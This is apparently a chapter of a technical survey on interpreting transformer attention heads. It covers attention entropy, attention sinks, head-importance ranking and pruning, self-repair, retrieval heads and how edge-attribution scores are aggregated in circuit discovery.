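Each head in the first row is fully focused, but their averaged map has 1 bit of entropy and looks the same as the map in the second row. In the last two rows, one pair of heads has entropies of 0 and 4 bits and the other has 2 and 2. Both pairs average 2 bits, which hides the one sharply focused head.

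Averaging entropy over positions hides focus in the same way. A head that puts all its weight on a single token at one position in ten, and spreads its weight evenly over 16 tokens at the others, has an average entropy of 3.6 bits.

Averaging attention weights before computing entropy, rather than after, can change what researchers conclude. *EMAformer* (2025), which describes a forecasting model, computes the entropy of the head-averaged weights over seven data channels and treats values near the maximum of 2.81 bits as a sign that attention has become trivial. But the average would also reach 2.81 bits if seven heads each attended only to a different channel. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, warns that averaging attention matrices over a batch of samples before computing entropy systematically overestimates the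 entropy. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son et al., 2025) gives the same warning about averaging over token positions.

The entropy of the average is still useful for showing how much of the input the heads cover together. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports both numbers for an image model trained to have more specialised heads. The average entropy per head was lower than in the original model, while the entropy of the head-averaged map was high. Both numbers are needed to see that the heads had each narrowed their focus to different parts of the image.

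Another option is to keep the value for every token instead of averaging them. *RealFormer* (2020) computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of heads in adjacent layers for each token in 8,192 examples, then plots the full distribution for each pair.

### Longer texts allow higher entropy

The maximum entropy of attention over $n$ tokens is $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 3 bits for 8 tokens and 10 bits for 1,024. A head with an entropy of 3 bits therefore spreads its attention evenly over an 8-token text but is quite selective in a 1,024-token one. Comparing raw entropies between short and long prompts could show a difference that comes only from length.

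In a decoder, the maximum possible entropy also rises within a single text, because later positions can attend to more tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always zero, which makes the minimum over a whole text zero for every head.

The common remedy is to divide by $\log_2 n$, which puts every score between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues do this for each text. This gives texts of every length the same maximum score, but it makes the score depend on length in another way. A head that always divides its weight equally among 4 tokens has an entropy of 2 bits at any length, but its normalised entropy is 0.67 in a text of 8 tokens and 0.20 in a text of 1,024. Whether the head counts as more focused in the longer text depends on what the researcher wants to know.

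*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, uses normalised entropy by default and checks its results against other versions. One keeps only the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to one. Another keeps only the first 256 positions that a token can read. These versions have a fixed maximum, but they can discard most of the attention pattern. Suppose a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,023 others. Its entropy is 6 bits, but with $k = 4$ it drops to 0.03 bits. The 256-position version omits the most recent text for every token after the first 256. If enough texts of the same length are available, comparing those avoids all of these problems.

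### Attention sinks

A head can have low entropy without having a precise function. Its attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In many language models it goes to the first token, usually a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. The first token is then an attention sink, like the tokens that received most of the weight in the rollout maps.

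A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first of 1,024 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.79 bits out of a possible 10, which looks like extreme focus. If we drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights, the entropy rises to 10 bits.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested whether such heads affect a model's accuracy. They scored every head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average weight on the first token, then ablated the heads one at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a high-scoring head barely changed accuracy. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. When they pruned 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B, starting with the highest scores, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 0.648 to 0.641.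 Pruning 25% of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average more, from 0.673 to 0.631.

The pattern was clearest in the deeper layers. In Llama's early layers, removing heads with a fairly high score sometimes lowered accuracy. Sok and colleagues also cite evidence that removing the first token can badly damage a model trained with it, so the token can matter even where a particular head doesn't. A stable exam score could also hide a head that matters on a few unusual prompts, because the score is an average over questions.

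Reports of a head's entropy should also include its weight on the first token. The entropy after dropping that token and rescaling the remaining weights is also informative, though in the example above it describes only 5% of the head's attention.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Even with these problems, entropy can be a good predictor. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used attention spread to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. For each row they computed a relative of entropy,

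$$1 - \sum_s A_{t,s}^2$$

which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and $1 - 1/n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. They reduced this to one value per head over a stretch of text, then trained a probe on the values from all the heads. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. The choice of mean, maximum or minimum over tokens gave these results:

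| Model and dataset | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

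The mean was best or tied for best in all six cases. The choice of operator made a difference of at most 0.03 in five of them, but on MedMCQA with Qwen3-8B, the minimum did 0.22 worse than the mean. The choice would have seemed unimportant in tests on TriviaQA alone.

Answer length may explain some of the 0.95. Ostmeier and colleagues capped answers at 768 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on MedMCQA averaged 505, so some answers were probably cut off and counted as wrong. They removed such answers from the training data but not from the evaluation. If attention is more spread out in longer texts, the probe could be partly detecting which answers were cut off.

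Averaging over heads as well can remove much of the signal. The plain average over all heads, which needs no training, reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. It scored at least 0.80 on the three Qwen3 models but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, little better than guessing, although the probe given Llama's heads separately scored 0.74 to 0.94. That probe had the advantage of being trained on the same dataset it was tested on. Probes tested on datasets they had not been trained on did no better overall than the plain average.

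None of this shows that diffuse heads cause wrong answers. A hard question could make attention more diffuse and separately make a mistake more likely. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that diffuse attention marks associations that training has not yet settled. They found that the spread fell slightly more (by 0.0035) on questions that a small model was learning than on others, but this is also a correlation. To test for a cause, a researcher would have to keep the question fixed, change one head's attention weights, and see whether the answer changed.

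*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* concludes that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it. This conclusion comes from comparing two heads in the first layer with nearly the same entropy, 0.22 for one and 0.22 to 0.24 for the other, depending on the dataset. The paper treats low entropy as one clue to be checked against patching.

### Adding entropy to a pruning score

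Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it, and so tests whether focused heads are worth keeping. Choi and colleagues combined entropy with gradient-based head importance, the score that Michel and colleagues used:

$$\text{score}_h = \alpha\, \hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1 - \hat E_h)$$

Here $\hat I_h$ is the head's importance and $\hat E_h$ its attention entropy, each rescaled from 0 to 1 across the heads, and $\alpha$ is a weight the researchers tune. They remove the heads with the lowest scores first, so they are more likely to keep a focused head. They add entropy because a focused head and a diffuse one can have the same importance if their outputs are similar.

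They pruned BERT and tested it on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. These are the average scores over five random seeds:

| Heads removed | Importance alone | Importance and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.25 | 85.67 |
| 20% | 84.82 | 84.49 |
| 30% | 83.92 | 84.39 |
| 40% | 81.89 | 81.91 |
| 50% | 78.56 | 80.53 |

Adding entropy raised the average score by about 2 points with 50% of heads removed and by less than half a point at other pruning levels, except at 20%, where it lowered the score slightly. The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, with improvements of up to 15.2% in quality and 2.04 times in stability, which measures consistency with the unpruned model. Both figures match a single case in the main results, a grammar task called CoLA with half the heads removed, where quality rose from 59.48 to 68.52 and stability from 40.84% to 83.13%. In the five-seed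 results, CoLA accounts for about two thirds of the average gain at 50%, and three of the eight tasks got worse.

Ranking heads by entropy alone gives better evidence about focused heads. Removing the most focused half of BERT's heads left an average score of 66.44, against 69.82 for removing half at random, so the focused heads were more valuable than average as a group. But removing only the most focused 10% did slightly less damage than random removal, leaving a score of 86.01 rather than 85.67. This would make sense if some of the most focused heads were attention sinks, but the experiment did not check for them.

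The entropy term favors sink heads because their entropy is low, whereas Sok and colleagues' pruning method removes them first. Each method beat the alternatives it was tested against. Both results can hold if the model relies on some low-entropy heads and hardly uses others. Ablating a head is a direct way to find out which kind it is.

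## Ranking attention heads by importance

Ablating every head in turn gives a ranking by the damage that each removal does, but this is expensive for a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each of them on 1,000 inputs takes about a million runs. Most researchers use a cheaper estimate, usually the gradient-based score of Michel and colleagues:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

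Here $\xi_h$ is the head's switch (1 keeps the head and 0 removes it), $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's error on input $x$, and $N$ is the number of inputs. One forward and one backward pass per input give the derivative for every head.

Like attribution patching, the score treats effects as linear, so it can misjudge the effect of turning a head off completely. Michel and colleagues also divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, so a head's rank depends on the other heads in that layer. If all 16 heads in a layer score 2, each ends up with 0.25, while a head that scores 1 in a layer where the others score 0 ends up with 1.

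Michel and colleagues ablated heads one at a time in an English–French translation model and measured the change in BLEU, a score for how closely translations match human ones. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed BLEU significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. At the 1% significance level they used, about one of the 96 heads would pass by chance.

### Heads that matter on few inputs

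The gradient score and single ablation both average over inputs, so a head with a large but rare effect can rank low. For example, if removing head A changes the output by 5 on 1% of inputs and by nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.05, and it ranks below a head B whose removal changes the output by 0.1 on every input.

| Summary over inputs | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.10 |
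| 95th percentile | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99.5th percentile | 5 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.10 |

The mean ranks head B first, while the maximum ranks head A first, with a score 50 times head B's. A high percentile also ranks head A first, but only if it is above the 99th, so the researcher has to guess how rare the effect is. A head that mattered only for refusing dangerous requests would behave like head A in a sample of ordinary text.

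The maximum and the high percentiles are noisier than the mean because they depend on only a few inputs. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the inputs that head A affects, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. In a sample of 1,000, the 99.5th percentile is roughly the fifth-largest value, and there is a 97% chance that the sample contains at least five affected inputs.

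Measurement error is another problem. Resample ablation, a common form of ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on another input, so the result depends on which input the researcher draws. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found substantial variance between draws. Suppose a third head does nothing, but each measurement of its effect has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 inputs, its average will usually be within 0.06 of zero. Its expected maximum is about 2.5 over 100 inputs, 3.2 over 1,000 and 3.9 over 10,000, so ranking by maximum would place it far above head B, and testing more inputs would make the mistake worse. Remeasuring the highest-scoring inputs with fresh draws would expose the error, because a real effect would recur.

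One compromise between the mean and the maximum is to average over only the tokens where a head contributes most to the correct next token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) used the top 2% of tokens for each head, which would give head A a score of 2.5 and head B a score of 0.1.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao et al., 2020) scores each head by taking the maximum over the token pairs in each example, then averaging over 200 examples. This raises the score of a head that matters at one place in every text, but head A would still score 0.05. Keeping only 10% of BERT's heads gave about 60% accuracy on an inference task with this score, and about 40% with the score of Michel and colleagues. The two methods also calculate gradients differently, so the maximum may not explain the gain.

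### Pruning by rank

Michel and colleagues removed heads in order from least to most important, without retraining. They removed 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. Ranking heads by the gradient score gave better results than ranking them by the effect of ablating each one alone.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model by a learned gate, and added a penalty for every gate that stayed open. Removing 38 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on a standard translation dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. They kept training the encoder as the gates closed, so the remaining heads could adapt. Their result shows how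 few heads a model can be trained to use, whereas Michel and colleagues measured how many heads could be removed from an existing model without retraining it.

The heads pruned last in Voita and colleagues' experiment had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. The most important head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in a sentence. It spread its attention fairly widely, so ranking heads by how focused they are would have placed it too low.

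Heads that rank highly for one task often matter for others too. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one BERT on five tasks and pruned the top 30% of heads for each task in turn. Accuracy on an inference task fell from 83.9% to 58.2% when they pruned that task's own top heads, and to 59.3% when they pruned the top heads for a question-answering task. Pruning a random 30% of heads lowered it only to 80.7%.

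### Why single effects do not add up

A ranking gives each head its own number, but the effect of removing a head can depend on which other heads remain. With two heads there are three simple cases:

| How the heads work | Damage without head 1 | Damage without head 2 | Damage without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does a separate job | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

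If either of two heads can perform a task alone, ablating them one at a time gives both an importance score of zero. A researcher who prunes by this score will remove both heads, and the model will lose the ability. If the task needs both heads, adding their scores counts the same damage twice.

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has a well-studied example of the middle case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference for "Mary" as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores it converts to probabilities. Three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the preference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and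 the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues proved that scores from the intact model can't always find such backups. An idle backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. Their alternative measures how much a head's effect grows once a chosen set of heads $S$ is gone:

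$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the heads in $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change, giving more weight to tokens the model considers likely. With the three name movers as $S$, this score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation and 0.67 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. The method needs a suitable $S$. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

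Another approach is to remove many heads at once and average the results. In each of 3,000 trials, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, ablated a random quarter of a video model's 384 heads. They scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. In one model, removing the top-ranked quarter lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 4 points. But removing a set of heads that attend to nearby parts of the video did more damage than removing the same number of top-ranked heads. Even a score based on joint ablations can miss the combined effect of a particular set of heads, because it gives each head a single number.

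A short list can also leave out most of the heads that support an ability. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated passage by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, which removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1%. Ablating the same number of heads from outside the group removed only 2.9%, so the number of missing heads doesn't explain the loss. Ablating a control set with the same number of heads in each layer as the group removed 90.5%, but half of those heads were also in the group, so this control can't separate the effect of the particular heads from the effect of their layers.

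### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components of a model offset the loss of an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because dropout randomly switches off components during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain its self-repair.

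Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the total change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the logit rose after the ablation, but averaging hid most of this variation.

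One purely arithmetical cause is that the model rescales the residual stream before computing its logits. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amplification offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Some heads also act as counterweights: they work against the answer in the intact model, and do so less when the signal they oppose is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 Small name task to two such heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. They removed the signal from an upstream component in steps. A backup head would respond only after enough of the signal was gone, while a counterweight should respond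 in proportion to the amount removed. Of 81 downstream components in four models, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded this way, and all seven were counterweights.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many heads thought to be backups are already active in the intact model, and researchers could find them there. Gong and colleagues' method is needed to find backups that are idle in the intact model. With either kind of backup, ablating a single head understates that head's contribution.

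The amount of repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated enough heads in six Pythia models to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored slightly more than 0.5 logits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Ablation would therefore make the same direct contribution look unimportant in the small model and important in the large one.

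Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top even if ablation understates their effects. They expect more mistakes among borderline heads, where the cutoff separates heads with similar scores.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a text into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a short statement, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text, then asking a question that the needle answers. A head copies a token if it gives its largest attention weight to a token in the needle that matches the one the model is producing. Its score on a test is

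$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens that the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, which combined three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads reduced the models' scores on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered them much less.

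*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the cutoff as a setting to tune. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, because it counts only exact copies.

A head that copies the whole needle in 10% of tests has the same average score as one that copies a tenth of it in every test. Wu and colleagues recognized that the average hid differences between contexts, and they also counted how often each head copied at least one token of the needle. Twelve heads in a version of Llama-2-7B did so in every test, while weaker heads were active only on certain tokens or in certain contexts.

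### Scoring heads at each generated token

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately at each generated token instead of averaging. The needle in their test was a random string of letters and digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at some step, but only about 13 were active at a typical step, and roughly 6 of those were also active at the next step. The count of 238 includes any head that retrieved even once, so it can only grow as the model generates more text.

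Lin and colleagues then asked whether a fixed list would cover the heads active at each step. They ranked heads by their average scores and compared the top of this list with each step's active heads, using Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{|D \cap S|}{|D \cup S|}$$

The similarity between the set of heads active at a step, $D$, and the fixed list, $S$, is the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.35 with the top 20 heads, 0.21 with the top 50 and 0.12 with the top 100. Lin and colleagues concluded that even the longer lists miss most of the step-specific heads.

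The paper's own numbers support the opposite conclusion. If a list of 100 heads contains all 13 active ones, the similarity reaches its maximum of 13/100, or 0.13, because the other 87 heads still count in the denominator. The reported 0.1236 is close to this maximum.

We can also work out the overlap. The two sets together always contain at least 100 heads, because the fixed list alone has 100, so

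$$|D \cap S| = J \times |D \cup S| \ge 100J$$

Averaged over steps, the overlap is at least $100 \times 0.1236 = 12.4$ heads out of an average of 12.97, or about 95%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Active heads per step | Jaccard with top 100 | Highest possible | Active heads in top 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 99% |
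| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.180 | 0.202 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 99% |

These percentages are approximate, because they assume that the average number of active heads and the average similarity cover the same steps. They are also consistent with the count of 238 heads. At least 138 of those heads must lie outside the top 100, but fewer than one of them is active per step on average. The similarity fell as the list grew because many of the added heads were inactive at any given step. To measure coverage, Lin and colleagues could have divided the overlap by the number of active heads, $|D \cap S|/|D|$, which can't fall when the list gets longer.

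A fixed list of 100 therefore includes nearly all the heads that retrieve at each step, but it doesn't show which 13 or so are active. Lin and colleagues tested whether this matters by ablating heads. At each step they had the model predict a token, masked the heads attending to that token in the needle, and ran the step again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed at nearly every text length and position. Masking the top heads on the fixed list did much less damage.

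This comparison favours the step-specific heads, because the experimenters chose them for attending to the token the model was about to produce. Some of the fixed heads attended to other tokens at that step, so masking them could not remove the same information. The number of fixed heads also matched only the average number of step-specific heads. When 25 heads were active, the step-specific test masked all 25, while the fixed test still masked about 13. A single bad step was enough to fail, because one wrong character counted as complete failure. Masking the whole top 100, with a control that masks 100 other heads from the same layers, would show whether the fixed list contains the heads the model depends on.

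Lin and colleagues also ran a test without this advantage, in which a probe predicted the active heads from the model's final hidden state. They used five heads to choose which passages the model could see when answering questions, then scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The predicted heads did better than five fixed heads on Llama-3.1-8B (0.56 against 0.51) but worse on Llama-3.2-3B (0.50 against 0.54). On the other three models, the difference was less than 0.02. With ten heads on Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted heads scored 0.39, while the fixed heads and ten heads drawn at random for each retrieval both scored 0.38.

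## Adding attribution scores over positions and examples

To find a circuit, researchers score the connections between components, called edges, because a head's importance score doesn't show which later components use its output. An edge has a separate effect at every token position of every example, and which edges end up in the circuit depends on how researchers add up these effects.

### Edge attribution patching

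Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching from components to edges. Their method needs a prompt $x$, a second prompt $x'$ that differs in some key detail, and a measure $M$ of the model's behaviour, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. An edge $e$ from component $u$ to a later component $v$ gets the score

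$$g(e) = (z_u - z_u^*)^\top \nabla_v M(x) \approx M(x) - M(x \mid e \leftarrow e')$$

Here $z_u$ is $u$'s output on $x$, $z_u^*$ is its output on $x'$, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to $v$'s input. The right-hand side is the drop in $M$ after patching the edge with its value $e'$ from the second prompt, so a positive score means the edge raises $M$. Syed and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. If $z_u - z_u^* = (0.5, -1)$ and the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$, the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

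Syed and colleagues score every edge for a pair of prompts using two forward passes and one backward pass, then keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. They compared the resulting circuits with ones that other researchers had found by hand for three tasks. Their method did better overall than an older one that patches edges one at a time.

On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a related gradient score only to pick out neurons that might matter at chosen token positions, then intervenes on those neurons.

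### Signed and absolute sums

Suppose an edge has an effect of +2 on half of the examples and −2 on the other half. Three common summaries give three different answers:

| Summary | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x g_x$ | 0 | How much would average performance drop if we patched the edge on every example? |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lvert g_x \rvert$ | 2 | How strongly does the edge affect an example, in either direction? |
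| Mean positive part | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max(g_x, 0)$ | 1 | How much does the edge help, ignoring any harm? |

The mean is better for deciding whether to delete the edge permanently, and the mean absolute value is better for listing every part of the model that takes part in a task.

If $P$ is the mean positive part and $Q$ is the mean size of the negative part, the mean is $P - Q$ and the mean absolute value is $P + Q$. Reporting $P$ and $Q$, which are both 1 in the example, therefore gives all three summaries. $P$ and $Q$ still don't show how the effect varies between examples. An edge that scores +1 on every example has the same $P$ and $Q$ as one that scores +2 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

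Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of an edge's score for each pair of prompts and then average, so the edge in the table would score 2. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, averages each component's signed score over 500 pairs and then ranks components by absolute value. A component with the same pattern of effects as the edge in the table would score 0 and rank last.

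### Positions first or examples first

If every sum is signed, it doesn't matter whether the researcher adds over positions or examples first. The order matters when there is an absolute value between the two steps. Here are two edges, each scored at two positions in two examples:

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in example 1 | +2, −2 | +2, +2 |
| Scores in example 2 | +2, −2 | −2, −2 |
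| Add positions, take absolute values, average examples | 0 | 4 |
| Average examples, take absolute values, add positions | 4 | 0 |
| Take absolute values first | 4 | 4 |

Edge A has the same effects in both examples, but its effects at the two positions are opposite, so adding over positions first hides it completely. Edge B has opposite effects in the two examples, so adding over examples first hides it completely.

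Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the scores come from a linear approximation, so adding the signed scores over positions gives the score for patching all of them together. Edge A's total of 0 is therefore a prediction that patching it at every position would change nothing, but the total is a poor guide to whether the edge matters at either position.

Researchers usually add attribution scores over positions first. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sums an edge's scores over positions and then averages over examples. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) chooses a rule for combining scores according to the data. It builds circuits from SAE features and keeps only features whose average effect is large in absolute value.

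When all the prompts follow one template, one method treats the same feature at two positions as two separate nodes and averages each node's effect over the examples. When the prompts vary, the method adds each feature's signed effects over positions and then averages the sums over the examples, so a feature appears in the circuit only once.

The first rule preserves the position of each step. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit has features that detect the subject's number at "athlete" and others that detect the start of the clause at "that". Attention then carries the number to the last word, where the model chooses between "do" and "does". With the second rule, the same features could appear, but the diagram would not show this sequence, and a feature like edge A would be missing.

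### Cancellation and overrating

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that come from adding scores across positions. The first is cancellation, where positive and negative scores offset each other, as in edge A. The second is overrating edges that have small effects at many positions. If one edge scores 5 at a single position and another scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions, their sums are 5 and 10, so the second edge ranks higher even though its effect at any position is at most a tenth of the first edge's.

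They tested for both errors on the GPT-2 Small name task. For cancellation, they ranked edges by the sum of absolute scores over positions and examples, then ranked them again after adding signed scores over positions within each example. For overrating, they compared the same absolute sum with a ranking that used only each edge's largest absolute score in an example. As a control, they applied a single method to three different subsets of the data. The table shows how much of the list of top edges changed:

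| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overrating | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The choice of sum changed the lists four to seven times as much as the choice of data did. But this test doesn't show which list is better, because Haklay and colleagues did not patch the edges the lists disagreed on. Whether the second error is an error also depends on the purpose. An edge with 20 small effects may well matter more in total than one with a single large effect. But it is a poor choice for a circuit that specifies positions, because including all its effects takes 20 entries.

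This result seems to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which found a loss of only 7% to 13%. Part of the difference probably comes from the task. That paper's models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the two prompts in each pair differed in a way that gave only five positions any score. The last position had 64% to 74% of the total, so there was less to cancel.

The two findings would be compatible even on the same task, because the total depends mostly on the largest scores, while a ranking can change wherever two edges are close. Suppose a model has twelve edges with nonzero scores, and a researcher keeps the top ten:

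| Edges | Absolute sum, each | Signed sum, each |
|---|---|---|
| Eight strong edges | 100 | 100 |
| Two edges with mixed signs | 30 | 0 |
| Two weak edges | 20 | 20 |

The absolute sums add up to 900 and the signed sums to 840, so signed summing loses only 7% of the total. But the two weak edges replace the two mixed edges in the top ten, which changes 20% of the list. To check whether cancellation affected a circuit, researchers should compare the lists of edges as well as the totals.

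### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues avoid adding over positions by scoring each edge separately at each position. When $u$ and $v$ are at the same position, the formula above applies directly. Handling attention takes more work because it connects different positions.

A head's attention weights at position $t$ come from comparing a query vector at $t$ with a key vector at each position it can read, and the information it copies is in value vectors. To score the connection from position $s$ to position $t$, Haklay and colleagues take these steps:

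1. Replace one vector, such as the value at $s$, with its counterpart from the second prompt.
2. Recompute the head's output at $t$, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Multiply the change in that output by the gradient of $M$ with respect to it.

They repeat this for keys and queries. To build the circuit, they start from the model's output at the last position and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. They then remove anything with no path back to the input.

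One test of this method used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 41. Circuits that treat positions separately were about as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none. The method also has many more edges to choose from, with about 590,000 for a prompt in the name task in GPT-2 Small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

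### Grouping tokens by role

Separate positions are easy to average over examples when every prompt has the same length. If one prompt begins "The war lasted" and another begins "The Black Plague lasted", the third token is a verb in the first and part of a name in the second. Haklay and colleagues solve this by dividing each text into spans with roles, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They score every edge between individual tokens, add the scores of all edges that connect the same two roles, and average over examples:

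$$g(e_{\text{role}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_{e' \in f_x(e_{\text{role}})} g_x(e')$$

where $f_x(e_{\text{role}})$ is the set of token-level edges in example $x$ that correspond to the edge between roles. To test the finished circuit on a text, they convert each of its edges back to that set.

These sums are signed, so effects can still cancel on a smaller scale. Opposite effects at "Black" and "Plague" would cancel, as would opposite effects in different examples.

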